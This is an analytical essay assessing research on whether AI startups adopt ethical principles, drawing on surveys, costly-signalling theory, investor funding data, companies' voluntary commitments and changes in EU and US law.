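Startups had no legal duty to adopt AI principles in 2021, but their suppliers, customers, investors and employees could make doing so a condition of working with them. Impink lists all four as groups with a stake in how ethically a startup builds its AI.

The best evidence on employees comes from Ahmed and Jia. Firms that advertised more AI jobs requiring a PhD were more likely to publish principles, as were those that published more AI research. The number of AI patents a firm held made no clear difference. This fits their view that firms make commitments to attract research scientists. This pressure can restrain a firm, but perhaps only while such scientists are scarce. Ahmed and Jia also note that many companies cut their AI ethics teams during layoffs.

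Ahmed and Jia searched for the AI principles of 8,734 firms that had AI patents or had posted at least five AI job advertisements. They found published principles at only 125, or 1.4%, compared with the 58% adoption rate among the startups surveyed by Bessen, Impink and Seamans. Of the 125 firms, 86 were public companies, which leaves at most 39 private ones. The two rates are compatible, because many firms on Ahmed and Jia's list did little or no AI research, and the search covered only English text on official websites. A startup could also answer yes to the survey if it had only an internal document or an understanding among the founders. But the gap suggests that many of the startups' principles were never published, so outsiders couldn't hold the startups to them.

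The published principles were also very similar. Ahmed and Jia found that privacy, transparency, fairness and bias came up repeatedly, and they suggest that firms borrowed ideas from public bodies. There is nothing wrong with borrowing good rules, but it means we can infer little from a firm's principles about how much thought it has given to its own product.

Small firms may also have fewer ways to enforce the policies they adopt. In *Understanding Ethical Practices in AI*, Baldwin, Ghanavati and Wörsdörfer (2025) surveyed 414 people in 43 countries who work on AI. Respondents' written answers suggested that mid-sized companies and government bodies had stronger ethical frameworks than smaller organisations. In his comments for HEC Paris, Impink warns that startups' policies may lack the oversight boards or audits that would encourage employees to follow them.

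### When a sacrifice is convincing

The claim that sacrifice shows sincerity rests on an idea that economists call costly signalling. An investor can't see directly whether a founder is committed to ethical development. An action can reveal it if a committed founder would find the action worthwhile and an indifferent one would not. In symbols, if *B* is the benefit of being believed, the action separates the two when

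*c*(committed) < *B* < *c*(indifferent),

where *c* is the net cost of the action to each kind of founder.

Suppose a reputation for ethics is worth $200,000 to a startup, and a police force offers it a contract worth $250,000 in profit. A founder who is indifferent to ethics would accept, because refusing would cost him $250,000, more than the reputation is worth. A committed founder might lose a valued engineer by accepting, so refusing would cost her only $100,000 on balance, and she would refuse. An investor who hears about these decisions learns something about both founders.

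A founder can copy a set of principles from another company's website at almost no cost, with or without intending to follow them. According to Gilbert + Tobin, the researchers argue in follow-up research that investors are unlikely to value a policy by itself, because a startup can choose not to enforce it.

Costly actions are better evidence of a startup's ethical commitment than stated principles, but they work as signals only if other people know about them. A startup that quietly declines a customer may be acting on its principles, but it sends no signal. How much a firm sacrifices also depends on how much money it has. A founder with two months of cash left may have to take a police contract she strongly objects to, while a rival with $20 million in the bank can refuse it without much conviction. Bessen and colleagues did not ask how large each sacrifice was, so their results can't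 distinguish firms with strong commitments from firms that could easily afford to act on weak ones.

The case for self-regulation may not depend on firms' sincerity. In 2018 Google withdrew from the competition for a $10 billion Pentagon contract, citing a conflict with its new AI principles. According to Ahmed and Jia, the decision followed employee protests over an earlier military project. Google gave up the chance of the contract whatever its executives believed, though sincerity matters more for predicting what a firm will do when nobody is protesting.

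### What investors seem to reward

The team's later research tested whether investors respond to principles and to actions. The researchers contacted 4,593 startups and received 376 responses (8%), which Impink presented in 2024. They combined the answers with funding records from Crunchbase and PitchBook and data on employees' skills from LinkedIn. The share of startups with principles was 59%, barely changed since 2021.

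According to Gilbert + Tobin's summary of the resulting paper, *The Role of Ethical Principles in AI Startups*, having an AI ethics policy was unrelated to funding, even after adjusting for a firm's location or whether a founder had an MBA. Taking only one pro-ethics action had little relationship with funding, but taking three or more different actions had a statistically significant relationship, which seemed stronger among startups working with complex systems such as neural networks. Startups that had a policy and had discarded data because of it were also more likely to obtain funding.

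The researchers conclude that investors notice and value these actions. This fits the theory of costly signalling, since the cheap step was not linked with funding but a series of more expensive steps was. It also suggests how self-regulation could sustain itself, because a startup could recover from investors some of the money it spent on ethics.

But funding could also lead to pro-ethics actions. A well-funded startup can afford an outside expert, a training course and more programmers. If it then raises another round because its product is selling, the data will show a link between pro-ethics actions and later funding even if no investor cared about ethics. The results for neural networks and discarded data have similar explanations. Startups with plenty of data attract venture capitalists, and they can also discard some of it more easily.

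To choose between these explanations, the researchers would need to compare startups with similar headcounts and prior funding totals, and establish that the actions came before the new funding. The survey recorded only whether a firm had ever taken each action. LinkedIn profiles might help date some of the hires, but would not show when a founder consulted an ethics expert.

It is also unclear which actions the result covers. Impink includes turning down business, whereas Gilbert + Tobin describe expert guidance, bias training, better training data and diverse hiring. The difference matters because turning down a sale reduces a firm's income, while most startups want to hire good programmers anyway.

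Even if investors reward ethical behaviour, they can reward only what they see. *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance* (2026) draws on work by the economists Roland Bénabou and Jean Tirole, who showed that visible good deeds can dominate unseen effort when the audience judges only the deeds. An investor can look up a startup's staff on LinkedIn in minutes, but checking whether its engineers tested a model for bias takes much longer. A founder who wants to impress investors therefore has reason to spend on hiring first.

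Investors' statements are encouraging but inconclusive. In Project Liberty Institute's *Pioneering VC Survey*, from March 2026, nine in ten venture capital investors saw a financial opportunity in responsible AI. But saying so requires as little of an investor as adopting principles requires of a startup. Records of deals that investors refused on ethical grounds would be stronger evidence.

### From careful firms to fairer products

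The clearest flaw in the argument for self-regulation is that the surveys don't support its conclusion. Neither the 2021 survey nor the follow-up measured whether any product became fairer, safer or more private. To find out, researchers would have to test products from startups with and without AI principles, for example by comparing error rates for men and women.

Some of the costly actions might make a product less fair. Bessen and colleagues cite research showing that a model may need to take sensitive information into account instead of ignoring it. A startup that scores loan applicants could delete their ethnicity from its training data and still discriminate, because postcodes or job histories may carry the same information. The deletion would also make the discrimination harder for its engineers to detect. The survey could still count the deletion as a costly action the startup took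 for its principles.

The evidence for diverse hiring is somewhat better. Bessen and colleagues cite a field experiment in which greater diversity among programmers reduced prediction errors, although no demographic group was more biased than the others. This is a reason to expect benefits from a mixed team, but a startup that has hired one woman may still be far from having such a team.

Turning down business has a different limitation. A startup that refuses to sell face recognition to an authoritarian police force avoids complicity, but the police can go to another supplier. The refusal protects the public only if most other capable suppliers also refuse, or if the remaining ones are noticeably worse or more expensive. In the survey, 23% of startups reported that they had ever turned down business over principles, so a rejected customer would probably have had plenty of alternatives.

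Research on everyday work inside companies gives further reason to doubt self-regulation. In *Towards Equitable Agile Research and Development of AI and Robotics*, Hundt, Schuller and Kacianka (2024) cite evidence that codes of conduct have no noteworthy effect on what developers do, because developers find the values too abstract or ignore them. *Guardrails versus Gatekeepers* (2025), a study of product managers who work with generative AI, found that about 80% of those surveyed had adopted at least one responsible practice, close to the share of startups in the follow-up that had taken at least one pro-ethics action. But the managers mostly chose practices that took little time or effort and fitted their existing incentives, such as keeping private data out of a chatbot.

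Few researchers have tested what such practices achieve. Deng, Balayn and colleagues (2026), in *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry*, reviewed 161 studies of people who build AI in companies. Of these, 106 used interviews and only two were controlled experiments. Deng and colleagues found that awareness of responsible AI had grown and the work had become more professional, but training and support from employers remained patchy. They want researchers to spend less time cataloguing known problems and more testing remedies inside real organisations.

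### Large technology firms as rule-makers

Bessen and colleagues warn in the conference abstract that the costs of data sharing and of ethical policies may create a trade-off between more competition in AI products and more ethical production.

Bessen, Impink and Seamans worry about self-regulation because, in their view, large technology firms have set the norms that governments did not. They stress that these firms wrote policies to fit their own business models, reduce their liability and limit the risk of a public relations disaster. Those aims only partly overlap with the public interest. A rule designed to protect a cloud provider from bad press may barely address the harm that a small company's medical software could do to patients.

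The conflict with competition arises because startups may get both data and ethical norms from the same large partners. A startup that relies on such a partner may adopt better practices, but it also becomes more dependent on a company it might otherwise have competed with. Impink found in his 2026 study that access to large firms' data processes makes it easier for AI startups to enter the market but does not remove the barriers to growth. If a government helped startups do without these partners, it might increase competition but lose one of the ways ethical norms spread.

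The costs of ethical behaviour may also be harder for small firms to bear, because they have less data to spare. If every firm followed the same strict principles, the market could end up with fewer startups.

This is a reasonable hypothesis, but the survey provides little evidence for it. Bessen, Impink and Seamans did not measure competition, and many of the data partners may not have been large firms. In the working paper, they also name customers' industries as a likely source of ethical norms.

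If large firms set the standard, it matters how well they keep their promises. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) studied 16 companies that had signed eight commitments to the US government in 2023 and 2024. They turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and looked for evidence in what each company had published by the end of 2024. The average score was 53%, and scores ranged from 13% for Apple to 83% for OpenAI. Amazon, Google and Microsoft, the three firms that Bessen, Impink and Seamans name most often, each scored at least 60% and were among the top six.

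Companies did worst on protecting model weights, the numerical values that make up a trained model, with an average score of 17% and zeros for 11 of the 16. A company with a low score may still have kept its promise, since most of the commitments did not require disclosure and firms have good reasons to keep some security measures secret. High scores also don't show that the promises changed anything, because companies may have already planned to take the same steps. Still, Wang and colleagues could check companies' conduct against a common text. Outsiders have much less to check when startups write their own principles and, as often happens, keep them private.

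### The law since 2021

Since the survey, the European Union has added the AI Act to its privacy law. Wang and colleagues contrast the Act with voluntary schemes because its requirements are mandatory. The EU has also revised its Product Liability Directive. According to Pablo Baquero, a law professor at HEC Paris, people can now claim for injury, property damage or data loss caused by certain software defects, but the directive does not cover discrimination. In the United States, President Biden's executive order on AI also contained binding requirements, but the government later rescinded it and left the voluntary commitments in place.

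These changes make the 2021 answers useful as a record of what startups did before Europe had a general AI law. They also make a repeat of the survey harder to interpret. A European startup that adopts principles today may be preparing to comply with the law, and its answer to "Do you have ethical AI principles?" would not show whether it adopted them voluntarily.

The same difficulty may partly affect the older answers, since firms often act before a law arrives. Deng and colleagues recommend that policymakers use the expectation of regulation to get companies to build their capacity for responsible AI. If some startups in 2021 adopted principles because they expected regulation, their behaviour is evidence that the prospect of regulation works, and weaker evidence that firms would do the same without it.

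Startups do not necessarily object to regulation. The entrepreneurs whom Winecoff and Watkins interviewed saw privacy law as beneficial and in line with their own values, though they were less uniformly positive about the US Food and Drug Administration's approval process for medical devices. Many also described marketing their products as "AI" to win over investors and clients while privately regarding the term as a buzzword. Founders who do this could also promote ethical principles that they don't follow in practice, which is a reason to be cautious about voluntary statements.

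### How others have used the research

The law firm Gilbert + Tobin used the follow-up to advise startups that ethics is worth the investment. The firm reports the 8% response rate and notes that a policy alone brings no funding. But it writes that investors "reward" startups for taking costlier actions, which treats a correlation as cause and effect. A founder who followed this advice by paying for bias training and an ethics consultant might do some good, but could not count on raising more money.

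The survey covered only startups, so it can't compare them with large companies. HEC Paris therefore goes beyond the data when it lists among its key findings that startups "may lead on AI ethics despite having fewer resources". Impink is more cautious on the same page, where he says that firms of every size face ethical problems and that larger ones have more resources to deal with them.
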